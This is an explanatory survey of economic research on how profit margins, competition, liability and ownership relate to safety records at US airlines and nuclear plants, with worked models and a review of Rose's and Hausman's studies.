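# Profitability, market structure and safety records in airlines and nuclear power

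## The two industries and how their safety is measured

Commercial airlines and nuclear power plants supply most of the statistical evidence on whether a firm's finances, or the competition it faces, affect how safely it runs a dangerous technology. Both industries operate equipment that can kill many people at once, and both answer to a specialised safety regulator. Their economic rules changed abruptly while their safety rules stayed in force, so economists could compare firms before and after the change. The same question now arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, but these companies have no comparable accident record.

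### Profit, competition, ownership and pricing

Profitability, competition, ownership and pricing are often confused in this debate. Profitability is how much a firm earns. Airline studies usually measure it by operating margin, which is operating profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Competition is how many rivals seek the same customers, and it usually falls with consolidation, when fewer companies come to run more of the routes or plants. Ownership is who owns the plant or airline, and pricing is whether a government or a market sets the price. Economic deregulation removes government control over prices and market entry but does not change the safety rules.

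Greater exposure to competition can, unexpectedly, go together with high profit. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, studied US reactors that passed from price-regulated utilities to companies selling power at market prices. Hausman notes that nuclear plants in those markets historically earned very large operating profits because they could produce power far more cheaply than the fossil-fuel plants they competed with.

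According to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), advocates of renewed airline price control argue that competition squeezed profit margins and that squeezed airlines cut corners on safety. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested the link from margins to accidents and found that airlines with higher margins had fewer accidents the following year. Rose added that this result does not support a case for or against economic deregulation. Such a case would also require knowing how deregulation affected profits, and whether airlines under price control had provided too little safety, too much or about the right amount.

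### How the two industries changed

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled the fares and routes of US airlines. Because airlines could not undercut one another on price, they competed on service. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended that control, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) continued to set and enforce safety rules. Of the 35 large airlines that Rose followed from 1957 to 1986, nine entered scheduled interstate service after 1978, and eleven left the industry before 1986, most of them through merger or acquisition.

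The FAA still regulates airline safety, which affects how every airline result should be interpreted. An airline's finances alone determine its safety effort only where it would choose to do more than the FAA requires. Elsewhere, its effort also depends on the cost of compliance, the chance that inspectors will detect a violation and the size of the penalty. A weak statistical link between profit and safety could therefore mean either that money does not affect safety or that regulation leaves little room for it to do so.

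Davis and Wolfram (2011) recount in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that regulated utilities ran the US nuclear power industry for its first four decades, and that most of them owned only one or two reactors. They worked under cost-of-service regulation, which sets a utility's prices to cover its costs plus a permitted return. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers, also called merchant generators. Economists call these sales divestitures. The buyers built up fleets, and by 2011 the three largest companies controlled more than a third of US nuclear capacity. A sale could therefore change a reactor's owner, its pricing rule and the size of the fleet it belonged to within a short time.

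The industry's worst US accident came two decades before those sales, in March 1979, when the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The industry responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which operators inspect one another. The government regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating site and can order an immediate shutdown, according to its *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The United States had 94 operating reactors when the NRC completed that report in August 2025.

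### Accidents and incidents in the air

An aviation accident is an event that involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An incident is a reported hazardous event that involves none of these, such as a near collision. Researchers usually divide the number of each by the number of departures, because the risk of a trip depends roughly on how many times the aircraft takes off.

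Accidents are better data than incidents. An airline can hardly hide an accident, and most stem from things it controls or influences, such as crew error, poor maintenance and inadequate training. But accidents are rare. Rose counted about three per million departures in 1980–86, compared with 87 incidents per million in 1981–86. A single accident can therefore transform a small carrier's record. One airline in Rose's later survey had two accidents in five years, which gave it a rate above 51 per million departures, while the next highest rate in the group was 12.5. These figures imply that the airline made fewer than 40,000 flights in those five years.

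Incidents are plentiful, but someone has to decide to report them. A conscientious airline may report a larger share of its hazards than a careless one, and so look worse. In the mid-1980s, new air traffic control software began to flag aircraft that came too close together, and the number of recorded near collisions appeared to rise, whether or not flying had become more dangerous. Incident counts also include more events that controllers cause. In Rose's data, international flights had only 1 to 5 percent of the incidents expected on comparable domestic flights. Rose thought under-reporting probably explained at least part of that gap, since the FAA knows less about what happens outside US airspace.

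### Scrams, fires and radiation doses

Reactor accidents are so rare that studies of nuclear safety rely almost entirely on lesser events. The most common is the scram, which the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines as the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapid insertion of the control rods, whether automatic or triggered by an operator. Scrams are one kind of initiating event, an unplanned shutdown or power change that signals a malfunction. Hausman describes initiating events as unplanned power changes, but Lei and Tsai (2019) describe them as unplanned emergency shutdowns. Their paper, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, also reports that correcting problems of data and method shrinks the estimated effect of divestiture. Even the NRC keeps more than one count, because its staff must judge from each event report whether the reactor was running and how far operators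 had planned the shutdown.

A scram is an ambiguous sign because it shows both that something went wrong and that the protective system worked. A company selling power at market prices loses revenue every hour a reactor is shut down, so it has reason to reduce the number of scrams. It can do this through better maintenance, which makes the plant safer, or by continuing to run through a fault that ought to stop the reactor.

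Hausman also used fires, escalated enforcement actions (the NRC's response to more serious violations) and the radiation dose that workers receive. A count of fires gives a small blaze the same weight as one that threatens safety equipment. Enforcement depends on the inspectors as well as the plant, so a stricter NRC would record more violations even at reactors that had not changed. Worker dose measures harm from routine operation, which may not track the risk of a meltdown, and it also depends on the radiation standard in force. The American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* discusses a May 2025 executive order that told the NRC to reconsider its rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable". If plants let doses rise under a looser rule, the increase would be weak evidence that an accident had become more likely.

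Some of these measures have become less useful as plants have improved. The typical plant had six automatic scrams a year in the early 1980s, while most plants had none in 2007, according to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). A count that is zero at most plants hardly distinguishes a good operator from a mediocre one. The NRC's overall grades, which sort reactors into five performance categories using inspection findings and numerical indicators, have the same problem. In July 2025, 92 of 94 reactors were in the top category and the other two were in the next. For 2025 as a whole, five of 95 reactors were in the second category (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

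### Inferring care from outcomes

Economists would most like to observe care, meaning whatever a firm spends or gives up to make an accident less likely or less harmful, but they rarely can. Airlines do not publish comparable figures for the quality of their maintenance, crews and procedures, and Rose judged the available data too poor to model safety spending directly. Most studies therefore relate a firm's finances or ownership to its accidents and infer that differences in care explain the link. Rose used the previous year's operating margin because an accident brings repair bills and lost customers, which reduce profits in the year it happens. A study that used the same year's margin could mistake low profits caused by an accident for a cause of it.

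Three statistical tools recur in this literature. The simplest is the Poisson count, a standard model for events that are individually unlikely but have many chances to occur. Every flight carries a tiny risk, and the expected number of accidents is the number of flights multiplied by the accident rate. Rose let that rate depend on the airline's characteristics:

expected accidents = departures × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

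Here the x's are features such as operating margin and average flight length, and the b's are the effects to be estimated. The exponential keeps the predicted rate above zero. For small changes, b times the change in x is approximately the proportional change in the accident rate. If b for operating margin is −1, a margin five percentage points (0.05) higher goes with an accident rate about 5 percent lower. In a Poisson count the variance equals the expected number, so when the expected count is nine, the actual count typically varies by about three in either direction by chance alone.

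A within-firm comparison, which economists call a fixed-effects model, measures each airline against its own long-run average to test whether it has more accidents than usual after years in which it earned less than usual. Suppose some airlines have able managers who are good at both making money and avoiding crashes. More profitable airlines would then tend to be safer even if neither profit nor safety affected the other. The within-firm comparison removes the effect of such differences between airlines if they stay constant, but not if they change over time, as when a new management team arrives. It also discards all the evidence from comparing one airline with another.

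Hausman used difference-in-differences to study reactors. As an invented example, suppose that plants that were sold went from 1.0 unsafe events a year to 0.5, while plants that stayed with their utilities went from 1.0 to 0.7. Events fell by 0.5 at the sold plants and by 0.3 at the others, so the estimated effect of the sale is a reduction of 0.2 events a year. The method works if event rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales. It measures the combined effect of everything that came with a sale. New ownership and market pricing arrived together at these reactors, so comparing sold with unsold plants cannot by itself separate their effects.

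### How many accidents a study needs

All these methods need enough events to separate a real change from luck. An airline with 300,000 departures a year and a rate of three accidents per million departures can expect 0.9 accidents a year. If it became 7 percent safer, about the size of the effect Rose estimated for a typical variation in operating margin, the expected number would fall to 0.84, and the share of years with no accident would rise from 41 to 43 percent. Over ten years the expected total would drop from 9 to 8.4, while luck alone could easily produce anything from 3 to 15.

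Under the Poisson rule, an expected count of n accidents has a standard deviation of √n, or 1/√n as a share of the total. By the usual standard of two standard deviations, a 7 percent change can be distinguished from luck when 2/√n is no more than 0.07. That requires about 800 accidents, or some 900 years of this airline's flying. Even this figure is too low, because the calculation treats the old accident rate as exact, and a test with that many accidents would still miss the change about half the time.

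A more realistic test compares two groups of airlines with equal traffic, one of them 7 percent safer than the other. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, it needs about 3,000 accidents in each group. At three accidents per million departures, a total of 6,000 accidents corresponds to about two billion departures.

Rose's data covered 726 airline-years with an average of 1.348 accidents each, or roughly 980 in total. These accidents gave more statistical power than they would in a two-group test, because margins varied widely and the best and worst years were several standard deviations apart. Even so, detecting an effect of 7 percent for each standard deviation of margin requires about 1,500 accidents by the same 80 percent standard. The largest of the early data sets was therefore still somewhat too small for the effect it was used to find, and Rose thought small samples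 might explain why earlier studies had found no link. Incidents provide more data, since the example airline would report about 26 of them a year, but they have the reporting problems described above.

Catastrophes are too rare for reliable statistical comparison. Rose's thirty years of data contained only about 120 fatal accidents. US commercial nuclear power has had one accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, and a single event is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, a range too wide to support any comparison of owners or profit margins.

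Researchers therefore study small events and assume that they rise and fall with the risk of large ones. Hausman states that the risk of catastrophe is "not directly measurable" and that its link to the measured events is a presumption. There is some reason to accept this presumption, because minor incidents often reveal the conditions that can lead to more serious accidents, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The presumption is more plausible for disasters that begin inside the plant, such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, than for one like Fukushima, which began with an earthquake and a tsunami.

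The NRC has tried to narrow the gap by weighting events by their danger. Its staff calculate how likely each significant malfunction was to lead to reactor core damage. They generally call a malfunction a precursor if that probability, or the increase in it, is at least one in a million. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors from 2015 through 2024. Two of them, both failures of the outside power supply, made up about 65 percent of the total risk. Preventing half of the other 72 would have cut the count almost in half but the calculated risk by less than a fifth.

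A single year of data can also change the trend in such counts. A year earlier, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2024) had found that precursors declined over 2014–2023, with a probability of about 1 percent that a trend so strong would appear by chance. When the ten-year window moved forward to include 2024, which had ten new precursors, that probability rose to 60 percent, and the NRC now reports no trend.

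## Why profit or competition could change spending on safety

A firm that considers only its finances will buy a precaution if the losses it expects to avoid exceed the price. Profit and competition can change both sides of that comparison by affecting how much the firm has to lose in an accident, how much a dollar of safety spending costs it today, and how much customers will reward it for being safe. Most economic models of this choice leave out the safety regulator, so they describe what a firm would do if it were not required to do more.

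### Limited liability

A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages a court could order it to pay. It cannot pay more than it owns, and the law generally protects its shareholders from paying the rest. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of damage, but the utility can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant whose risks outweigh its benefits, and then spend too little on running it safely.

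Let x be the firm's spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, L the damage and A the firm's assets. Under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any harm it causes, it chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) · min(L, A)

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) uses this expression in slightly different notation. The efficient level of care, meaning the level best for everyone taken together, instead minimises x + p(x) · L.

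As an invented example, let p(x) = 0.1 · e^(−x), with x in millions of dollars a year, and let the damage be $1,000 million. With no care the risk is 10 percent a year, and each extra million dollars of care cuts the remaining risk by about 63 percent. The firm goes on spending until the last dollar of care saves one dollar of expected liability, which gives

x = ln(0.1 · min(L, A))

A firm with at least $1,000 million spends about $4.6 million and leaves a risk of 0.1 percent. A firm with $100 million spends about $2.3 million and leaves a risk of 1 percent. A firm with $10 million or less spends nothing. The firm with $100 million spends $2.3 million less than a firm with at least $1,000 million, and this adds $9 million a year to the expected harm, nearly all of which falls on other people.

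In this model, wealth improves safety only up to the size of the possible damage. If an accident can do at most $1 billion of damage, a company with $50 billion takes no more care than one with $1 billion. Care depends on the firm's assets, not its profits. Profits matter if the firm keeps them, or if victims can claim them after an accident, in which case Shavell adds them to what the firm stands to lose. A profitable company that pays all its profits out to shareholders has no more reason to take care than an unprofitable one with the same assets. The number of competitors is not part of the model, although an industry of many small firms will contain more that are judgment-proof.

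Spending on safety also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if its care fell short of a legal standard, so meeting the standard eliminates its liability rather than just making it less likely. If courts set the standard at $4.6 million in the example, any firm with more than about $368 million would meet it. Under strict liability, a firm of that size would spend only $3.6 million.

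Shavell's formula assumes that care is effort that leaves the firm's assets intact. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) showed that the result can change when the firm pays for care with money. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson 2002) gives a simple version in which the firm chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x) · (A − x), where p(x) is the chance of an accident and A is the firm's assets. Victims cannot collect money the firm has already spent on care, so a dollar of care costs the firm only 1 − p(x) dollars. If the chance of an accident is 30 percent, that is 70 cents, and a discount of this size can lead a firm with limited assets to spend more than the efficient amount. For rare disasters the discount is trivial. The firm with $100 million in the example gets one cent off each dollar, and its spending falls by about $13,000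 because paying for care also leaves it with slightly less to lose.

Compulsory insurance can restore some of the missing incentive if the insurer can see what the firm does. The insurer then charges a careless firm more, so the firm pays for the risk in advance. If the insurer cannot tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators (another of Shavell's examples), full insurance weakens the utility's reason to train them.

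Studies of pollution provide some evidence for this channel. In work summarised by the American Economic Association, Judson Boomhower compared how large and small oil and gas drillers in Texas responded to a 2001 law that made them insure against damage beyond their own assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) counts this study among those with strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect. Lenders' liability also matters. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon 2021) found that borrowers committed 17.54 percent more environmental violations after a US law made secured lenders less responsible for cleaning up polluted collateral. The effects were stronger among firms close to bankruptcy.

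### The survival of the firm

When a firm fails, its owners lose the profits it would have earned later as well as its current assets. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017) that includes this loss and allows a firm to fail in two ways, through an accident or through poor earnings. Taking more care makes failure through an accident less likely, but it costs money, so it makes failure through poor earnings more likely.

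A simplified version shows how the two dangers pull against each other. Let V be the value today of the firm's future profits, and let q(x) be the chance that poor earnings bankrupt it, which rises with x. If an accident would also bankrupt it, the firm minimises approximately

x + p(x) · (A + V) + q(x) · V

If the firm with $100 million of assets also has future profits worth $200 million, and poor earnings are no threat, it behaves as if it had $300 million at stake. It then spends $3.4 million on care instead of $2.3 million, and its accident risk falls to about 0.3 percent. If its future profits were worth $1,400 million, it would spend $5.0 million, more than the efficient $4.6 million.

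Suppose instead that the firm is struggling, and that each extra million dollars spent on care raises its chance of failing through poor earnings by two percentage points. With $200 million of future profits at risk, that adds an expected loss of $4 million, so each extra million of care costs the firm $5 million in total. The firm cuts its spending on care to $1.8 million, which leaves an accident risk of 1.7 percent, higher than limited liability alone would produce. Evans and Gilpatric reach the same qualitative conclusion, that care falls when poor earnings are the main threat to survival and can exceed the efficient level when accident liability is the main threat.

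Valuable future profits can therefore make a firm more or less careful, depending on which danger is closer. Trout also questions the assumption that care can only reduce earnings. That assumption is reasonable for a polluting factory, whose victims are not its customers, but less so for an airline, whose passengers may pay for safety. When a firm is likely to either succeed greatly or fail outright, as may be the case for a company launching a major new product, its care may no longer rise steadily with its assets.

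Shareholders of a firm close to insolvency may also prefer to take risks. Suppose an airline must repay $100 million at the end of the year and can find only $98 million. If it does nothing, it fails and its shareholders get nothing, but if it cuts maintenance by $2 million and avoids a crash, it survives. Because the shareholders would otherwise get nothing, the extra risk falls on passengers and creditors. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, doubted that theory could settle how common such behaviour would be. Bankruptcy may be so expensive that firms avoid anything that makes it more likely. Failing airlines also tended to leave the industry through mergers, and a recent crash would lower the price a buyer was willing to pay.

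### Lack of cash and costly borrowing

A firm can have enough at stake to want more care and still be unable to pay for it. Aircraft and reactors are valuable, but an owner cannot quickly turn them into cash for training or repairs. If each dollar of care costs the firm an extra k dollars in interest and fees, it minimises

(1 + k) · x + p(x) · min(L, A)

With k = 0.25, the firm with $1,000 million in assets spends $4.4 million on safety instead of $4.6 million, and its accident risk rises by a quarter, to 0.125 percent. A firm that has only $2 million in cash and cannot borrow has an accident risk of about 1.4 percent, whatever its assets are worth on paper.

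Old debt can block safety spending even when a lender is willing to provide new money. Suppose a $2 million improvement would make a firm worth $3 million more, but $2 million of that gain would go to existing creditors by making their loans safer. The owners would pay $2 million to gain $1 million, so they refuse. Economists call this problem debt overhang, and Van Tassel's *Debt structure and environmental compliance* applies it to pollution control. In its model, a firm accepts loan terms that help keep it compliant only if public enforcement reaches a minimum level, which is higher for worse pollution.

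An extra dollar of profit should improve safety at a firm that has been putting off repairs for lack of cash, but not at a firm that already buys every precaution it considers worthwhile. A study that averages over both kinds of firm will find a weak effect even if the effect on firms short of cash is strong. Of the ways profit could affect safety, a shortage of cash best fits the popular argument that airlines under financial pressure skimp on safety, which economists have tested using operating margins.

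Pollution data again offer some support. Goetz (2018), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Responsibility*, used a change in US monetary policy that made it easier for some companies than for others to raise money. Toxic emissions fell at plants whose parent companies benefited more, and those plants were more likely to adopt pollution controls. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed roughly 350 US firms that eventually declared bankruptcy. Their rate of water pollution above permitted limits rose by 50 percent as bankruptcy approached, then returned to its earlier level after they filed. Filing halts most debt payments, so the fall is what we would expect if a shortage of cash had caused the rise. The fall also fits the survival model, because a firm that has filed no longer needs to cut care to avoid filing.

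### Reputation with customers

Customers who find out that a firm is careless can punish it by leaving. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, and separately Carl Shapiro, built models in the early 1980s in which this threat keeps quality up. For the threat to work, the firm has to earn more from keeping its customers' trust than it would save in the short run by cutting quality.

Suppose a firm earns a margin of m dollars a year from customers who believe it is safe, and could save s dollars a year by secretly cutting care. If customers discover the cut after one year and leave for good, the firm gains s once and loses m in every later year. At an interest rate r, those lost margins are worth m/r today. The firm keeps up its care only if m/r is at least s, or

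m ≥ r · s

If discovery takes T years, the firm enjoys the saving for longer and the loss lies further off. Comparing the two streams of money gives

m ≥ s · [(1 + r)^T − 1]

In the earlier example, a firm saves $2.3 million a year by cutting care from the efficient level to the level chosen by the firm with $100 million. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a margin of $0.23 million a year is enough to prevent the cut if customers find out within a year. The margin must be $1.4 million a year if they take five years, and $3.7 million if they take ten. A firm with a margin of $1 million a year would therefore maintain the efficient level of care in the first case and cut it in the other two.

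For dangerous technology, customers may learn nothing until there is an accident. Here the cut raises the yearly risk from p₀ = 0.1 percent to p₁ = 1 percent. A careless firm would usually go undetected for decades, while a careful one might lose its customers through bad luck. Leaving aside liability, the condition becomes

m ≥ s · (r + p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

This requires a margin of about $26 million a year, more than a hundred times the margin needed when customers find out within a year. Better information can therefore improve safety far more than a moderate rise in profits. Rose pointed out that insurers, pilots and cabin crew know more than passengers do and have their own reasons to act on what they know. Insurers can raise premiums, and crews can resist cuts or demand higher pay for the danger, although crews have less power if they cannot find equally good jobs elsewhere.

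Rose also noted that these reputation models do not link a firm's overall profitability to its safety, and that in some of them a firm may provide too much safety. The m in the condition is only the profit that would disappear if customers lost trust. An airline with the only convenient flights from a city may be very profitable but lose few passengers after a crash. If only a tenth would leave, it needs ten times the margin to have the same incentive as an airline that would lose them all. Competition weakens the incentive by reducing margins, but also strengthens it by giving customers somewhere else to go. In the models Trout reviews, the effect of lower margins usually outweighs the other, and reputation becomes less effective as the number of firms grows or their products become more alike.

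### Competition and safety research

In the simplest models of competition, the number of firms does not affect how much care each one takes. If care has a cost per passenger, as a more thorough check before each flight does, every airline chooses the level of care that minimises the sum of that cost and the expected harm per passenger. That level is the same whether the airline carries one million passengers or ten million.

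Research is different, because its cost does not depend on how many customers the firm serves. Suppose a programme costs F, lowers expected accident costs by b dollars per customer, and would benefit an industry of Q customers divided equally among n firms. A single firm will pay for it only if

b · Q / n ≥ F

With F = $30 million, b = $1 and Q = 100 million, a monopolist gains $100 million and funds the research. Three firms would gain about $33 million each, so each would still have reason to fund it. Four firms would gain only $25 million each, so none would pay for it, although the industry as a whole would gain more than three times the programme's cost. The incentive is even weaker if rivals can copy the results. Joint funding can solve the problem. US car insurers, for example, fund a shared institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

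Competition can also increase spending on safety when firms use safety to win customers from one another. Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum, whose literature reviews Trout draws on, find that the effect depends on how easily customers can switch between products. Firms may even spend too much on safety when their products are close substitutes, because a small safety advantage can win many customers. If the products are poor substitutes, each firm behaves more like a monopolist and spends too little.

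A firm's incentive to spend on safety depends as much on who gets hurt as on how many firms there are. Suppose a product causes $5 of expected harm per unit, which the firm could eliminate for $3. If the harm falls on customers and they know about it, they will pay up to $5 more for the safer version, so the firm can gain up to $2 a unit even if no court holds it liable. If the harm falls on neighbours, customers pay nothing extra, and a firm that spends the $3 has higher costs than its rivals. It then has a reason to act only if it faces liability, regulation or some private cost of malfunctions, such as lost revenue when a reactor shuts down. Trout classes a fatal plane crash caused by a manufacturing defect as harm to customers and a reactor meltdown as harm to third parties. Competition could therefore improve safety at airlines without doing so at nuclear plants.

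Airline passengers rarely choose an airline for its safety. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage models two airlines with different levels of risk and different fares. If the safer one charges $10 more and its crash risk is lower by one in a million, it attracts the passengers who value avoiding a crash at more than $10 million. Both airlines prefer to differ in this way because it lets them avoid a price war. If a government fixes fares in the model, both choose the same middling level of safety. In practice, airlines of the same type and region usually have indistinguishable safety records, even where airlines set their own fares. Savage attributes this to passengers not noticing above-average safety and so not being willing to pay for it. Because passengers are poorly informed, an airline can also cut safety for a while and still charge the usual fare.

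An airline still spends on safety even if passengers don't reward it for doing so, because a crash destroys aircraft, injures staff and leads to claims and higher insurance premiums. In Savage's model, the airline spends on prevention at least until another dollar reduces these expected costs by only a dollar. Competition can therefore have its largest effect on safety spending above that level.

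Evidence from other industries on how the number of firms affects safety spending is thin and contradictory. Trout cites a 1986 study that found more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, and later work that contradicts it. Competition may also change how much liability a government should impose. In Hou's (2023) theoretical model, limited liability encourages firms to produce more but take less care. The gain in output shrinks as competition grows, which strengthens the case for making firms pay for more of the damage. The first firm to reach the market may also gain a lasting advantage, a possibility central to models of AI races. Firms then have to choose between spending on safety research and spending on reaching the market sooner.

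### Shared reputation and free-riding

An accident at one firm can damage the whole industry. The public may turn against nuclear power in general, or a government may impose costly rules on every operator. This collective reputation gives each firm some reason to be careful, but usually too little, because most of the damage from its own accident falls on its competitors.

Suppose an industry has twenty plants, and an accident at any of them costs the industry $1,000 million in lost business, or $50 million per plant. This example ignores liability and uses the same risk formula as before. A company that owns one plant counts only its own $50 million loss, so it spends $1.6 million on care and leaves a yearly risk of 2 percent. A company that owns ten plants counts $500 million, spends $3.9 million on each plant and leaves a risk of 0.2 percent. A company that owns all twenty spends $4.6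 million on each and leaves 0.1 percent. In this example, consolidation makes the plants safer even if it does not raise profits.

Twenty separate owners could get the same result by agreement. If they all spent $4.6 million, each would face a total expected cost of $5.6 million a year, compared with $21.6 million if they all spent $1.6 million. But an owner that broke the agreement alone would cut its own cost to about $3.6 million. Each owner therefore gains a lot from the agreement but would gain more by cheating, so industry self-regulation needs a way to inspect and penalise members. With fewer members, inspection is easier and each bears a larger share of the loss. The incentive to make an agreement disappears if the public can tell good operators from bad ones, because customers may then move to the careful firms after an accident.

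Under the Price-Anderson Act as it stood in 1987, US reactor owners shared the cost of a serious accident at any one plant. Private insurance covered the first $160 million of damage outside the plant. The owners of about 100 reactors would then pay up to $5 million each, and the owner of the damaged reactor would pay no more than the others. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, calculated how such payments would affect when an average plant installed a required safety system. They assumed that the system cost early adopters $17 million and cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03 to 0.027 percent.

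In this calculation, rewarding an individual plant's care shortened the delay in installing the system much more than increasing the collective penalty did. With the $5 million payment, the plant waited 3.81 years. Raising everyone's payment to $65 million shortened the wait to 3.58 years, while reducing the payment by 30 percent for plants that had installed the system shortened it to 1.65 years.

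### What each channel predicts

The predictions below hold everything else constant. "More firms" means that the same total output is divided among more companies.

| Channel | Effect of higher profit on care | Effect of more firms on care |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | Raises it if the firm keeps the profit as assets, until assets equal the possible damage | None directly; lowers it if each firm has fewer assets |
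| Survival | Raises it if accidents are the main threat; higher current earnings also reduce the pressure to cut care | Lowers it if rivalry makes failure through poor earnings more likely |
| Cash and borrowing | Raises it at firms short of cash; no effect at others | None directly; lowers it if rivalry drains cash |
| Reputation with customers | Raises it if the profit depends on trust and customers can detect carelessness | Unclear: margins are thinner, but customers can leave more easily |
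| Fixed-cost safety research | None directly | Lowers it, unless firms share the cost |
| Rivalry over safety | None directly | Raises it if customers bear the harm, can judge the risk and can switch easily; no such gain for third parties |
| Collective reputation | Raises it if an accident anywhere would destroy the profit | Lowers it, unless firms can police one another |

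## Profit margins and accident rates at US airlines

If airlines skimp on safety when they run short of cash, accidents should become more common after years of low profit, especially at airlines that find it hard to borrow. The first economists to look for this pattern found almost no evidence of it. Rose's 1990 study, which had far more data, found a modest link between low profits and accidents that was strongest at smaller airlines. Most later studies agree that financially healthier airlines have fewer accidents, but a model much like Rose's gave the opposite result on US data for 1991–2018.

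### Early studies

In 1986 Devra Golbe compared profits and accidents at 11 large domestic airlines over 1963–66 and again over 1967–70. According to Rose's 1991 review, the more profitable airlines had slightly more accidents, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In 1979 David Graham and M. Bowes had looked at accidents, maintenance spending and service complaints, and they too found little sign that poorer airlines were less safe.

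The early studies' samples were too small to settle whether profit margins are linked to accident rates. Eleven airlines over four years provide only 44 airline-years. Even with 100 accidents in that sample, a study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a link only if a one-standard-deviation rise in profit margin cut accidents by about a quarter. Rose later estimated a cut of about 7 percent, so the early studies would probably have missed a real link of that size. They also concentrated on the largest airlines, where Rose found the link to be weakest.

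Figures for the whole industry are no more informative. In a 1987 paper, Rose compared the industry's average margin with its accidents in the following year, over 1956–84. Higher margins went with slightly more accidents, but again chance could explain the result. Such a test has only one observation a year, and industry averages can hide a struggling airline's worsening record when a prosperous rival's improves. *Safety, profitability and the load factor for airlines in the USA* reports that profitability did not drive accidents in its simplest tests, which used only two variables at a time, but that other tests gave some evidence that it did.

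Rose's 1987 paper also sorted individual airlines into high-profit and low-profit groups in each of six periods between 1955 and 1983. The high-profit group had significantly fewer accidents in two periods, significantly more in one, and about the same number in the other three. After Rose controlled for differences in the airlines' operations, a profit margin ten percentage points higher was associated with 3.2 percent fewer accidents, but the standard error was almost as large as the effect. Some other versions of the model showed a clearer link.

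Surprisingly, airlines that spent less on maintenance per mile had about half to two-thirds the accident rate of those that spent more. Rose suspected that some other factor, such as international routes or older aircraft, raised both maintenance spending and accidents. An airline may also spend heavily on maintenance because its fleet is in poor condition, so spending is an unreliable measure of care.

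### Rose's 1990 estimate

The 1990 study related the number of accidents at each of 35 airlines to its operating margin in the previous year, using the Poisson model described earlier. It left out commuter, charter and cargo airlines, for which comparable data were not available.

The model also controlled for conditions that make some flying riskier. A 350-mile increase in average flight length was associated with 28 percent more accidents per departure. Foreign flights carried about 35 percent more risk than domestic ones, and Alaskan airlines had roughly three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere. Without these controls, the model could attribute an unprofitable Alaskan airline's accidents to its low profits when the real cause was harsh flying conditions. An airline's experience, measured by the miles it had flown since 1954, made no clear difference to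 its total accidents.

Rose also adjusted for each calendar year, which removed the effects of better aircraft and other changes that affected all airlines at once. The state of the economy may be one such influence. In *Economic pressures on airlines' safety performance*, Stamolampros (2022) tested general economic conditions, including fuel prices and stock market volatility, and found that most were strongly associated with safety across the US industry.

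The coefficient on operating margin was −0.969, so a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of 1981–86, this is a decrease from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident per four million flights.

The standard error of this estimate was 0.537, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the same rise in margin runs from about 15 percent fewer accidents to 0.6 percent more. By itself, the result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. When Rose analyzed the ten years before and the ten years after deregulation separately, higher margins were still associated with fewer accidents, but the standard errors doubled.

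The link between profit margins and accidents appeared larger for fatal accidents. According to Rose's 1991 review, a profit margin five percentage points higher was associated with more than 15 percent fewer fatal accidents, compared with about 5 percent fewer accidents of all kinds. The figure for fatal accidents is less precise because there were so few of them.

### What the within-firm comparison rules out

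When Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, the link between profit margins and accident rates became stronger and more precisely estimated. This is the study's best evidence that profitability itself affects safety, because lasting differences in management quality cannot explain it. The result also counts against the idea that the link exists only because airlines with a long-standing reputation for safety can charge more.

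Causes that change over time could still explain both low profits and accidents. An airline that expands too fast, for example, may both lose money and overstretch its mechanics. Accidents would then follow low profits even if lack of money had no effect on safety.

Using the previous year's margin does not completely solve the problem of accidents reducing profits. If an airline has two accident-prone years in a row, the first year's accidents lower that year's profit, and the second year's accidents then appear to result from the low profit. Rose checked whether airlines with more accidents than the model predicted in one year also had more than predicted in the next. Only about 8 percent of the excess carried over, so this problem probably explains little of the link between low margins and accidents.

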